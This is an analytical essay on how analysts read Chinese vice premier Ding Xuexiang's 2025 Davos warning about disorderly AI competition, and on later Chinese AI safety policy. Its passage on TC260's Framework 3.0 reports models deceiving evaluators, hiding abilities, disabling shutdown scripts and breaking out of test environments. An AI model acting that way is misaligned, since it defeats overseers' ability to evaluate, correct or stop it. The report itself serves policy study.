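# How analysts have read Ding Xuexiang's 2025 remarks on AI risk

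## What Ding Xuexiang said at Davos, and who spoke for China in Paris

Ding Xuexiang is a Chinese vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the top leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On 21 January 2025, he told the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland, that disorderly competition between countries over artificial intelligence would become a "gray rhino", a large, probable and visible danger that people neglect. Some analysts took the remark as a sign that China's leaders worry about AI and might be willing to discuss it with the United States. Others thought Ding was restating known Chinese positions for diplomatic gain.

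Ding is China's executive vice premier, the highest-ranked of its vice premiers. Since March 2023 he has also headed the party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which coordinates science policy across ministries, research institutes and industry. Before that he ran the office of Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, for about ten years. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, calls Ding China's top science and technology official in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #19*.

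People who study Chinese statements pay close attention to rank because senior leaders mostly speak in agreed language, which officials below them take as guidance for their own speeches and plans. A phrase from a Standing Committee member has probably had more vetting than the same phrase from a professor or an ambassador, and is likely to have more effect inside the government. Rank is a poor guide to sincerity, though, because a leader with the authority to commit the government can also use it to please a foreign audience. A speaker of Ding's seniority was also not new at Davos. Concordia AI notes that Premier Li Qiang, who ranks above Ding, had stressed AI safety there a year earlier.

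### The answer to Klaus Schwab

Ding did not mention the gray rhino in his speech. In the prepared address that the foreign ministry published, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism and Promoting Open and Inclusive*, Ding (2025) described AI as a flourishing technology that rich countries have and poorer ones lack, and proposed helping developing countries to build it. He named climate change, food security and energy security as major global challenges, but not AI. The Forum's own transcript, *Davos 2025* (Ding, 2025), has the same wording on all these points and ends before the questions.

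Ding spoke the day after Donald Trump began his second term as US president. Bela, Chen and colleagues pointed out in the South China Morning Post article *Ding warns Davos AI can be 'Ali Baba's cave' or Pandora's box* that he was the first senior Chinese leader to address global concerns since Trump's return to office. In the speech, Ding warned of imminent tariff and trade wars without naming the United States.

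Ding made his remarks on AI risk afterwards, in reply to Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier urges tech innovations for global benefit* (2025). The fullest official record in English is the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), a readout, or approved summary, written mostly in the third person. According to the readout, the question was how AI and other innovation could better serve the well-being of all humanity. Since the question was about benefits, Ding seems to have raised the risks on his own initiative.

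Ding began with the benefits of AI and other new technologies, which he argued bring revolutionary change. He said China shares its science with more than 160 countries and regions, especially in the Global South, to keep innovation from becoming "a game reserved for rich countries and rich people".

Ding then turned to risk, saying that a driver on a motorway who is unsure of the brakes will not feel safe accelerating. He was defending safety measures as a condition of rapid development, and did not suggest that any country should stop or delay its work on AI.

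Ding then said that China develops AI mainly to drive economic transition, modernise the country and give its more than 1.4 billion people a better life. He added that China would not blindly follow other countries or compete to excess. He portrayed the domestic problem as largely under control, saying that China already had robust regulation and was confident of managing the technology well.

The unmanaged danger Ding described was competition between countries. He called AI governance a challenge for the whole world and said that if countries "descend into a disorderly competition", the result would be a gray rhino "right in front of us". He wanted the United Nations, which he said had been effective in nuclear safety and biosecurity, to take the central role in AI, with all countries helping to write strong rules. With such rules, he said, AI would become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" rather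 than a "Pandora's box".

### Where the translations differ

There are several English versions of the answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, took the wording in its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) from C-SPAN's video of the session. The words appear to be the live interpreter's. The newsletter Geopolitechs published a translation labeled "transcript", but phrases such as "He stressed that" show that it translates a summary. Concordia AI translated parts of the answer for its newsletter. *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025), published in the state newspaper China Daily, mixes quotation with paraphrase.

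| Version | Rivalry between countries | What China says it will avoid | What China balances with development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai | "disorderly competition" | "excessive international competition" | security |
| Interpreter, as quoted by MIRI | "reckless competition" | not quoted | not quoted |
| Geopolitechs | "uncontrolled competition" | "unrestrained international competition" | security |
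| Concordia AI | "disorderly competition" | "reckless international competition" | safety |
| Cao | competition "without order or regulation" | "excessive competition" | safety |

A few of these differences change the meaning, but most are matters of tone. For example, "reckless" sounds more alarmed than "disorderly", and "excessive" leaves China plenty of room to compete.

One difference between the interpreter's version and the readout is timing. The interpreter's Ding warned of what follows "if we allow this reckless competition among countries to continue", which means that the race has already begun. A listener in January 2025 would naturally have heard this as a complaint about the United States and China. In the readout, countries have yet to descend into such competition, and governments can still avoid it.

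The versions also differ on what the gray rhino is. In Xinhua's report and in Cao's, disorderly competition could lead to a gray rhino. In Concordia AI's, the unchecked competition is itself the rhino. The Geopolitechs version is vaguer, with "gray rhino" risks becoming imminent if nations compete without control. But every version ties the danger to rivalry between countries, and in none of them did Ding call AI itself a gray rhino. A summary such as "China's vice premier called AI a gray rhino" is therefore wrong, and it makes the remark sound closer to Western warnings about the technology than it was. Ding also never said what harm the rhino would do.

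The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety, in the sense of preventing accidents and unintended harm, and security, in the sense of protecting the state, its information and its networks. Chinese officials habitually pair it with development. In the consulate's readout, Ding balances development against "security", which may make readers think of censorship or national defence. China Daily uses "safety", which may make them think of testing and alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend). Both translations are legitimate. The readout also has "nuclear safety" and "biosecurity" where Geopolitechs has "nuclear and biological security", and all of these very likely translate *anquan*. It would therefore be a mistake to base an argument about the leadership's view of frontier AI risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable systems, on the English word "safety" in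 a translation of this answer.

The last difference concerns diplomacy. MIRI quote Ding as saying "We stand ready", within the UN framework, to join all countries and the relevant international organisations in discussing robust rules. The readout has only a general statement that supporting the UN is important. The spoken version is closer to an offer, though one made to the world at large, through the UN.

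### What Ding did not mention

The readout, Geopolitechs' translation and the reports by Xinhua and China Daily do not mention superintelligence or loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The closest reference is Cao's to a Pandora's box of "uncontrollable risks", but those two words are the newspaper's own explanation, outside the quotation marks. Ding named no specific AI danger, such as weapons, cyberattacks or deception by machines.

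Chinese diplomats had been more explicit before. In a July 2023 speech that MIRI quotes, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that the world must prevent "risks beyond human control" and keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". Ding or his staff could have used similar language but chose broader terms, perhaps because the audience was largely business leaders or because the question was about human well-being. The difference is still a reason not to treat the Davos answer as the clearest Chinese statement on extreme risk.

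Ding also did not mention bilateral talks with Washington or the understanding that Xi and President Joe Biden had reached two months earlier, that AI should not control nuclear weapons. When he cited nuclear history, he drew only on the UN's role, though much of the restraint of the Cold War came from treaties that Washington and Moscow negotiated directly.

### What China had already proposed in 2023

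Much of the answer was already in the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's main statement of what it wants from international rules on AI, which Xi introduced in October 2023. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, opens with the same point Ding made at Davos, that AI brings huge opportunities along with risks that are hard to foresee. The ministry then asked countries to give equal weight to development and *anquan*, exchange information, cooperate on preventing risk, and agree on a governance framework and standards. It also supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

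The Initiative went further than Ding did on several points. The ministry listed controllability among the qualities AI systems should have, which is closer to the problem of losing control than anything in the Davos answer. It called on countries to prevent terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups from misusing AI, and urged all countries, especially major powers, to be cautious in developing and using military AI. Other passages, which served China's interests more plainly, stated that suppliers of AI products should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and that no state should use a technical lead to manipulate opinion abroad or interfere in another country's affairs.

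So Ding's points about the UN's central role, the balance of development and *anquan*, and the need for shared rules were all at least fifteen months old when he spoke. He added the warning about competition. Concordia AI claims that nobody had applied either "gray rhino" or "disorderly competition" to the international AI race before. The Initiative stayed in use after the speech, and China (2025) submitted it as a contribution to a UN panel on science and technology that met ten months later, in November.

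### Zhang Guoqing's speech in Paris

Zhang Guoqing, not Ding, gave China's speech at the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments that France and India hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. He spoke on 10 February as Xi's special representative. The two men are easy to confuse because both are vice premiers and they spoke about AI to foreign audiences within three weeks of each other. Zhang ranks below Ding because he belongs to the 24-member Politburo but not to its Standing Committee.

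Zhang's message was milder than Ding's, judging by the summary in Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), which does not include the gray rhino comparison or a warning about disorderly competition. Zhang told the summit that China was willing to work with others to promote development, safeguard security and share the achievements of AI. He described China's part in global AI governance as highly responsible and presented the 2023 Initiative as its proposal to the world. He asked other countries to develop AI for good, cooperate on innovation, spread the benefits more widely and improve global governance, and he invited software developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month.

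China signed the summit's closing statement along with some 60 other parties, while the United States and Britain did not. Concordia AI saw sending Zhang as a significant step up from 2023, when China sent a vice minister to the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in England. The choice does seem to show more diplomatic attention, but it is weaker evidence of concern about risk, because the Paris statement was mainly about developing AI and signing it required little of China. A group of Chinese institutions also launched CnAISDA at a side event in Paris, presenting the network as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

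### Costly signals and cheap talk

Whether words like Ding's are evidence of intent depends on what an insincere speaker would lose by saying them. A costly signal is a statement or act that would badly hurt a speaker who did not mean it. A government could send one by opening its AI laboratories to foreign inspectors, because inspections would hurt a government that planned to cheat far more than an honest one. Cheap talk is a statement that has the same consequences for the speaker whether it is true or false.

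By this standard, most of Ding's answer at Davos committed China to little. He promised that China would not compete excessively, but he gave no limit or date that would let anyone show China had broken the promise. Supporting the UN did not require China to change its position. He offered no money and accepted no restriction on Chinese companies.

Even a statement that doesn't bind the speaker can be informative when speaker and listener want the same outcome. If both Beijing and Washington would lose from an AI disaster, a Chinese leader has little reason to lie about wanting to prevent one. But China would also gain if its warnings persuaded only the United States to hold back, so an insincere leader would have good reason to give the same speech.

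Foreign listeners can easily miss that Chinese officials may treat a Standing Committee member's warning as an instruction, and start writing rules and spending money in response. A leader who didn't want that would have some reason to avoid the phrase "gray rhino", even in Davos. How large this effect was depends on what Chinese ministries and regulators did next.

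## How analysts read the speeches, as concern or as diplomacy

### The case that Ding was worried

Analysts who read Ding's answer as real concern argue mainly from his choice of words. Concordia AI made the fullest case, in the issue of its newsletter covering January to March 2025. It said that the two phrases were new to the subject of international AI competition. It also said that top officials have rarely called a specific risk a "gray rhino", and that when they did so in finance, "concrete government action" tended to accompany the label. Concordia AI concluded that Ding's remarks "signal a heightened sense of concern" and that China still hoped to avoid an unconstrained arms race in AI.

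The inference is reasonable. If officials seldom call something a gray rhino, and usually act when they do, subordinates learn more from the term than from another routine call for safe AI.

Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder and chief executive, quoted a different part of the answer. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, published in Time magazine on 13 August 2025, he replied to Americans who think the United States must race because China is indifferent to safety. He quoted Ding's line about the brakes and concluded that "true speed requires control". For Chinese leaders, he wrote, safety is a prerequisite, not a constraint. He supported this with a list of regulatory measures, but his passage on Ding leaves out the gray rhino. Because Tse runs Concordia AI, the op-ed and the newsletter represent one organisation's view.

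MIRI put Ding's answer first in its list of promising signals, published in April 2026. In July it moved the answer to second place, behind a new speech in which Xi spoke of AI escaping human control. MIRI quotes Ding's gray rhino sentence and his passage about UN rules but omits his remark about brakes. The list was meant to collect statements that show a Chinese wish to coordinate, so it contains no evidence against such a wish and is not a balanced assessment.

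Both organisations have reasons to look for signs that Beijing is open to cooperation. Concordia AI promotes work on frontier risk in China and cooperation with researchers abroad. It and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab have published a framework for managing frontier risk, which AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes as a significant step for Chinese risk evaluation. MIRI wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligent AI, and such an agreement could not work without China.

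The analysts' interests don't make their readings wrong, but may help explain what they leave out. Concordia AI's summary, Tse's passage and MIRI's excerpt all omit Ding's statement that China develops AI mainly for economic transition and better lives, and his assurance that Chinese regulation was already robust. Those two sentences make Ding sound much calmer about AI in China, though no calmer about rivalry abroad.

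### The case that he was repeating a position

Trivium China, a research firm that tracks Chinese policy, gave a cooler reading two days after the speech. *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos* (2025) treats the speech as a restatement of existing positions. The firm took Ding's unspoken message to be that China is not the US when it comes to AI policy, and noted that China had gradually taken its own positions on development, regulation and security.

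Trivium China's clients mostly want to know whether policy has changed, and "reiterates" is hard to fault as an answer to that question. Kendra Schaefer, the firm's head of technology policy research, did report a change when she commented on Xi's July 2026 speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' responses. She wrote that the Chinese government had substantially raised its attention to AI regulation, ethics and governance, and predicted more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish.

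The best evidence for continuity is Premier Li Qiang's appearance at Davos on 16 January 2024. Like Ding, Li gave a prepared speech and then answered a question about AI, in his case about China's role in governing it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #9* reports that Li said humans must control machines and that AI development needs a red line that everyone must observe. He also said AI should benefit most of mankind and asked that developing countries get priority. He mentioned expert committees on AI strategy and ethics that Shanghai, where he had been party leader, had set up years earlier. Concordia AI found no new policy in his answer.

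Li's red line and his insistence on human control are closer to a warning about loss of control than anything Ding said a year later, so the two answers do not show steadily rising alarm about the technology. Ding added the danger of rivalry between countries. Donald Trump's return to office the day before Ding spoke explains that addition at least as well as a new assessment of AI does.

The timing also gave Ding a diplomatic opportunity to present China as the steady power while a new American administration was threatening tariffs. His complaint about disorderly competition suited China's objections to US export controls on advanced chips. Concordia AI grants that the remarks were consistent with those objections and with China's usual rhetoric about cooperation. Ding's appeal to the Global South gave poorer countries a reason to prefer China's proposals.

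State media soon drew the contrast with the United States openly. *China pursues AI to benefit all* (Cao, 2025) cited analysts who thought Washington's refusal to sign the Paris statement in February had made China's 2023 Initiative more relevant. The article contrasted Vice President J.D. Vance's "America first" approach to AI with Zhang Guoqing's offer to share what China achieves. Xi's 2026 speech made similar appeals. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, observed that policymakers in Washington tend to dismiss such lines but are not the intended audience, and that most countries have no frontier AI laboratory of their own.

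Some Chinese scholars discuss this kind of influence frankly. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argued that "defining AI risk has itself become a new arena for international competition". According to Dong, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley's companies both the source of danger and necessary partners in controlling it, while European talk of trustworthy AI extends Europe's expertise in regulation. China's narrative, that AI safety is a global public good which a few nations should not monopolise, challenges Western dominance. Ding's appeal to the UN belongs to that narrative. The essay first appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper, so it is evidently acceptable to say this in public.

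Di Dongsheng, a Renmin University professor who often meets officials, is blunter about the commercial benefits. In *China's AI Strategy* (2025), Di urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary. Di wrote the essay as advice eight months after Davos, so it isn't evidence of Ding's intentions, but it does show how much China could gain from seeming the more generous and responsible supplier.

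### What followed when officials said "gray rhino" about finance

Concordia AI's claim about finance is the part of its case that can be checked against dated events. The term "gray rhino" reached a wide Chinese audience on 17 July 2017, when the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, used it in a front-page editorial on financial risk. Goldkorn (2017) writes in *China to tame 'gray rhinos'* that readers took it to mean four private conglomerates, Wanda, Anbang, Fosun and HNA, which had grown on cheap loans from state banks.

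The government did act against some of them. Goldkorn cites press reports that Xi had personally approved a ban on new state bank loans for Wanda's foreign expansion, and that three banks had stopped making new loans to HNA. BOFIT (2017), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported that China had created a Financial Stability and Development Committee that month to coordinate the regulators.

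But the crackdown had started before anyone used the label. Naughton, in *The Regulatory Storm* (2017), traces it to the 2015 stock market collapse and an insurer's hostile takeover attempts in 2016. All three financial regulators already had new leaders, and Xi had publicly backed the effort in April, three months before the editorial.

The property market fits Concordia AI's claim more closely. Guo Shuqing, then China's chief banking regulator, first called property bubbles a gray rhino in August 2020, according to Asia Times. On 20 August the central bank and the housing ministry issued new borrowing rules for developers, known as the "three red lines". According to Caixin's *China Caps Bank Loans for Real Estate, Homebuyers to Curb Systemic Risk* (2021), a developer's liabilities, excluding presales, could not exceed 70% of its assets, its net debt had to be smaller than its equity, and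 its cash had to cover its short-term debt. A developer that broke all three limits could not take on more debt. The rules began as a trial with 12 large developers, four of which, including Evergrande, already broke all three.

Guo Shuqing then went further and called property the biggest gray rhino among China's financial risks, according to *Real Estate Is Biggest 'Gray Rhino' Threat to China's Financial System* (Guo Yingzhe, 1 December 2020). Property-linked loans made up 39% of all bank lending at the time. On 28 December the People's Bank of China (2020) and Guo Shuqing's commission signed a notice that capped property loans as a share of each bank's lending. The caps ranged from 40% at the largest state banks to 12.5% at small village banks, and banks over the limit had several years to comply.

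In 2020 officials used the label twice, and numerical limits followed within weeks each time, which supports Concordia AI's reading. But regulators probably need months to draft such rules, so Guo Shuqing was most likely preparing the public for decisions the government had already made. The measures also continued a campaign against property speculation that, as Asia Times notes, had run for more than a decade.

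In other cases the delay was much longer. *Identifying 'gray rhinos' key to reducing their risk*, from the Shanghai finance school SAIF, reported in August 2017 that the party's top economic policy office had named five possible gray rhinos: shadow banking, the real estate bubble, debt at state-owned enterprises, local government debt and illegal fundraising. The red lines came three years after the real estate bubble appeared on that list. Naming five gray rhinos at once also makes the label look less rare than Concordia AI suggests.

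Xi used the phrase "gray rhino" on 21 January 2019, six years to the day before Ding spoke. According to Xinhua's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, he told provincial and ministerial leaders to watch for black swans and prevent gray rhinos. He was discussing risks in fields from ideology to technology and did not apply the phrase to AI competition, so the speech doesn't contradict Concordia AI's claim of novelty. He also asked for faster legislation on AI, gene editing and several other technologies. Narrower AI regulations followed, but Concordia AI reported that in March 2025 the legislature's leadership was still promising only more research on a general AI law. By then Chinese officials had known the phrase for years, and it had not always prompted them to act quickly.

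A more serious weakness in the analogy is that Ding's gray rhino was a contest between governments, which no Chinese regulator can cap. New safety tests for Chinese chatbots would do little to slow it. Guo Shuqing ran one of the two agencies that issued the lending caps, and the danger he described was on the books of Chinese banks, where regulators could measure it. The nearest equivalent to the property rules would be a limit on China's own part in the race, or an agreement with its rivals.

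### Whether the brakes are for slowing down

Ding's line about the motorway can support either caution or speed. Tse, who calls safety a prerequisite, seems to read it as a condition. A government applying that condition strictly would hold back a powerful model until its developer showed that people could control it.

In the rest of his answer, Ding favours speed, since his confidence in Chinese regulation implies that the brakes work and China can speed up. He gave no test that could show they had failed. Even Tse presents control as a way to go faster, perhaps because he was writing for Americans who fear that regulation would make them lose the race. Ding's defence of regulation as useful to growth is still some evidence of concern, since a leader who thought AI harmless would not need to defend regulation at all. But it is poor evidence that China would slow down.

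The brakes and the rhino also describe different problems. The brakes stand for safety measures that each country controls, while the rhino stands for the danger of disorderly competition between countries. A country with excellent safety measures may still refuse to use them if that means falling behind. Tse's passage uses only the brakes and MIRI's excerpt only the rhino, so readers of either would miss that Ding offered a domestic answer to the first problem and little beyond the UN for the second.

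### Zhang Guoqing's low-key delegation

Readings of Zhang's visit to Paris differ mainly in emphasis. Concordia AI stressed the rise in rank since Bletchley, while Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events, called the delegation high-level but "quite low-key". Both may well be accurate, since Beijing could have wanted to send someone senior without having much to push for.

Many Chinese attendees told Geopolitechs that the summit had shifted from safety towards development and innovation, so sending a senior delegation may have reflected as much interest in the market as in the risks. The government's support for CnAISDA, a new safety network, is similarly ambiguous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government backed the network mainly to take part in global discussions.

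### Worry about AI or worry about the United States

The remarks could be both sincere and strategic. A leader who fears an AI race has good reason to blame a rival for it, and one who mainly seeks advantage will look for a danger that listeners already believe in. Dong, who treats narratives about risk as tools of competition, also insists that technical work on safeguards remains essential. Cai Cuihong, an international relations scholar at Fudan University, similarly argues that AI intensifies great-power competition over technology, standards and narratives, while shared risks and intertwined supply chains hold the powers back from outright confrontation.

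Asking what Ding was worried about is more useful than asking whether he was sincere. "Disorderly competition" could mean a race in which developers neglect safety and someone builds a system that nobody can control. It could also mean a contest in which the United States cuts China off from chips and writes the rules without it. Ding may have been sincere about the second danger while giving little thought to the first.

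There is evidence that people close to the Chinese government take the risk of falling behind in AI seriously. In December 2024, a month before Davos, an official at a think tank with close ties to China's national security authorities published an essay on AI risks. According to Concordia AI's summary, these included cyberattacks, the difficulty of explaining what AI systems do, and the risk of developing more slowly than other countries. In Paris, Geopolitechs' author described a Chinese view that Washington had long tried to isolate China from AI governance, and that the network of Western safety institutes was setting standards without it. Someone who held that view would want the UN in charge of AI governance whether or not they feared advanced AI.

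Western specialists have also struggled to interpret clearer statements than Ding's. Five months before Davos, Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judged that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained entangled with geopolitical competition and the drive for better technology. Xi's speech of July 2026 explicitly mentioned loss of control. In comments for DigiChina, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, still doubted that the speech showed concern about alignment as safety researchers abroad understand it. She noted that "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Ding's remarks are open to even more doubt because they were vaguer than Xi's.

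Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, offered an explanation in the same collection that makes the two motives even harder to separate. Lu wrote that decision-makers in Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. As the models approach the frontier, leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that China shares their concerns, especially in markets where it wants its AI adopted. Lu left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic". On this account, progress in AI gives China's leaders more reason to worry about the risks and more reason to reassure potential buyers abroad, and either motive would lead to stronger language about safety.

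## Whether Chinese policy at home has matched the warning

If China's leaders were worried about AI when Ding spoke, their policies at home should reflect it. Domestic rules are better evidence than a speech in Davos, because Chinese companies have to spend time and money complying with them and China gets little credit for them abroad.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, give institutions and party documents more weight than speeches to foreigners. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. Singer and her colleagues cited a March 2025 remark by Xie Feng, China's ambassador to Washington, about AI "opening Pandora's box" as a sign of official concern about catastrophic risk. They found it "even more telling"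 that the Politburo held a study session on AI in April, only its second on the subject. At these sessions an expert briefs the party's leaders and Xi sets out his own view.

The body of their paper does not discuss Ding, who had used the image of Pandora's box two months before Xie. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) and a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy since 2017 do not discuss him either. These works are useful evidence about Chinese policy, but they contain no view of the Davos speech, so it would be wrong to cite them for Sheehan's or Singer's opinion of it.

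### Stronger warnings and few binding rules

Since Ding spoke at Davos, official statements have addressed frontier AI risk more directly, but none of the main ones puts a legal duty on the companies that build AI.

| Date | Document or speech | Risks it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2025 | Revised National Emergency Response Plan | AI safety in general | Officials who handle emergencies |
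| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | "Unprecedented" risks, none specified | No one directly, though officials take guidance from it |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Frontier AI risk and information control | No one |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | Loss of control, among other subjects | No one directly, though officials take guidance from it |
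| 14 September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Frontier AI risk and information control | No one, though regulators may use it as a yardstick |
| 16 November 2026 | Essay in Qiushi, the party's theory journal | Threats to human survival | No one |

The emergency plan came out five weeks after Ding's speech and replaced a 2005 version. According to Concordia AI, it lists AI safety among the risks officials should monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days after the plan came out, Xi told another Politburo study session that AI risks belong to public security, along with disaster prevention and food and drug safety. In September 2025, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines for grading and responding to AI security incidents. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guidelines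 do not explicitly address frontier risks, so they mainly prepare officials for more ordinary failures.

TC260's safety frameworks are much more specific. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main regulator of the internet and AI, and has issued a new version every September since 2024. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks. According to Sheehan and Singer, the drafters warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. To prevent loss of control, they proposed that people make the final decisions at critical stages and that AI systems have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

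TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further. It says that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively, meaning that AI systems help to make better ones, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement will outrun human control. It describes models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions, and cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts or broke out of a test environment into real systems. Western safety researchers would recognise all of these as frontier risks.

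Other parts of the document address older concerns. The drafters want to stop models from producing illegal information, which in China includes much political speech. They also list as a risk certain countries' use of export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. The term *anquan* therefore covers both a danger from AI itself and a grievance against the United States.

The frameworks are not law. Wen Yuheng, who teaches at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 is not mandatory but gives regulators a ruler to measure companies against, according to *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) on 杭州网, a Hangzhou news site. TC260 also quickly turns some of this guidance into technical standards. Sheehan and Singer note that it published a draft list of the standards needed for version 1.0 within four months. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, it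 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was written mainly for Chinese officials, standards bodies and developers. It has an official English translation, and TC260 presented the first version as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. But the government released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the UN General Assembly met the following week. That domestic focus is among the best evidence that China's concern about frontier risk is more than diplomacy, since a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have had little reason to write detailed guidance for its own engineers.

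China imposes binding rules on AI when the danger is political. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to conduct safety assessments, which Singer and colleagues say focus mainly on politically sensitive content. The main binding AI rules that regulators adopted in the months after Davos require companies to label AI-generated content. So the government has the legal tools and the will to constrain AI companies, but has so far used those tools mostly to control information. The legislature also added AI to an existing law on cyberspace in 2025, but Concordia AI found that the revision created no new obligations for developers.

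Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) from 央广网, the website of China's national radio. Wang's centre helped to draft version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Wang's remark suggests that such testing was still not routine twenty months after Ding had called Chinese regulation robust.

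### Specialists who disagree over the same texts

DigiChina asked specialists to comment on the official summary of the April 2025 Politburo session, and they reached quite different conclusions. Singer thought the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" was Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. He also took Xi's call for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response as a sign that regulation was imminent.

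Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought little had changed. The public summary of the Politburo briefing did not mention language models, general-purpose AI or superintelligence. Zheng Nanning, the expert who gave the briefing, had made his name in computer vision and pattern recognition rather than in the fields that were then booming. Toner allowed that the leaders might be thinking about newer issues but leaving them out of a public document.

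Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI took a position between these two. They agreed that "unprecedented" was new and added that documents at this level usually give safety a sentence or two, not a whole paragraph. But the leadership had already called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in 2018, and Xi named no particular danger. They concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's approach.

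Wagner and Zhou's reading has held up best. Singer expected regulation, but it had not arrived for frontier models more than a year later, when Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina that China still imposed only modest requirements on them. According to Kendra Schaefer, Xi called for risk monitoring and emergency response in a July 2026 speech, much as he had in April 2025. Either these were lasting priorities or officials had been slow to act on them, and quite possibly both.

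Toner's objection is weaker against the 2026 speech, in which Xi spoke openly of loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati wrote that this was Xi's first known use of the term about AI specifically, although he had used it in January about future technologies in general. She thought his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" might show concern about flaws in the models themselves. TC260's frameworks use the same two categories. In version 3.0, inherent risks include models that deceive their evaluators, and secondary risks include AI escaping human control. Wen says the secondary category dates from version 2.0, so Xi's speechwriters may well have taken the vocabulary from the regulator's technical work. If so, the frameworks have more influence than their legal status suggests.

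Schaefer noted that Xi, in the same speech, also recommitted China to open-source AI despite the safety concerns. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall every copy. A government that put loss of control first would probably be warier of publishing them. Some Chinese experts think openness helps safety. Singer and colleagues report that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, concedes that open models are easier to misuse but argues that outsiders can find their faults more easily. In October 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* analysed new Chinese export controls on AI and concluded that they would not end the open release of models. The motive for the controls is also unclear. When the press was still reporting such controls as a possibility, Arcesati could not tell whether they came from worry about alignment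 or about leaking technology to rivals.

The Qiushi essay of November 2026 contains the most alarming language. It describes an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI's abilities, in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. It appeared three days before Xi met Trump, so diplomacy may have influenced its timing. But Qiushi's main readers are party officials, and alarm addressed to them is better evidence of concern than the same words at a conference abroad.

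Official messages in 2026 were mixed. In September American AI researchers warned that powerful models could escape human control and even cause extinction. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. A day later, The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argued that Beijing had rebuffed this "fearmongering" and was more afraid that people would use AI to tear society apart. TC260 had just published a framework that covers both dangers, so the two articles may differ mainly over which danger Beijing puts first.

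### CnAISDA and the companies' promises

CnAISDA launched in Paris three weeks after Ding's speech, and it looks at first like the institutional follow-up that Carnegie's researchers value. Its founding document proposed early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. Several of the people behind it are plainly worried. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

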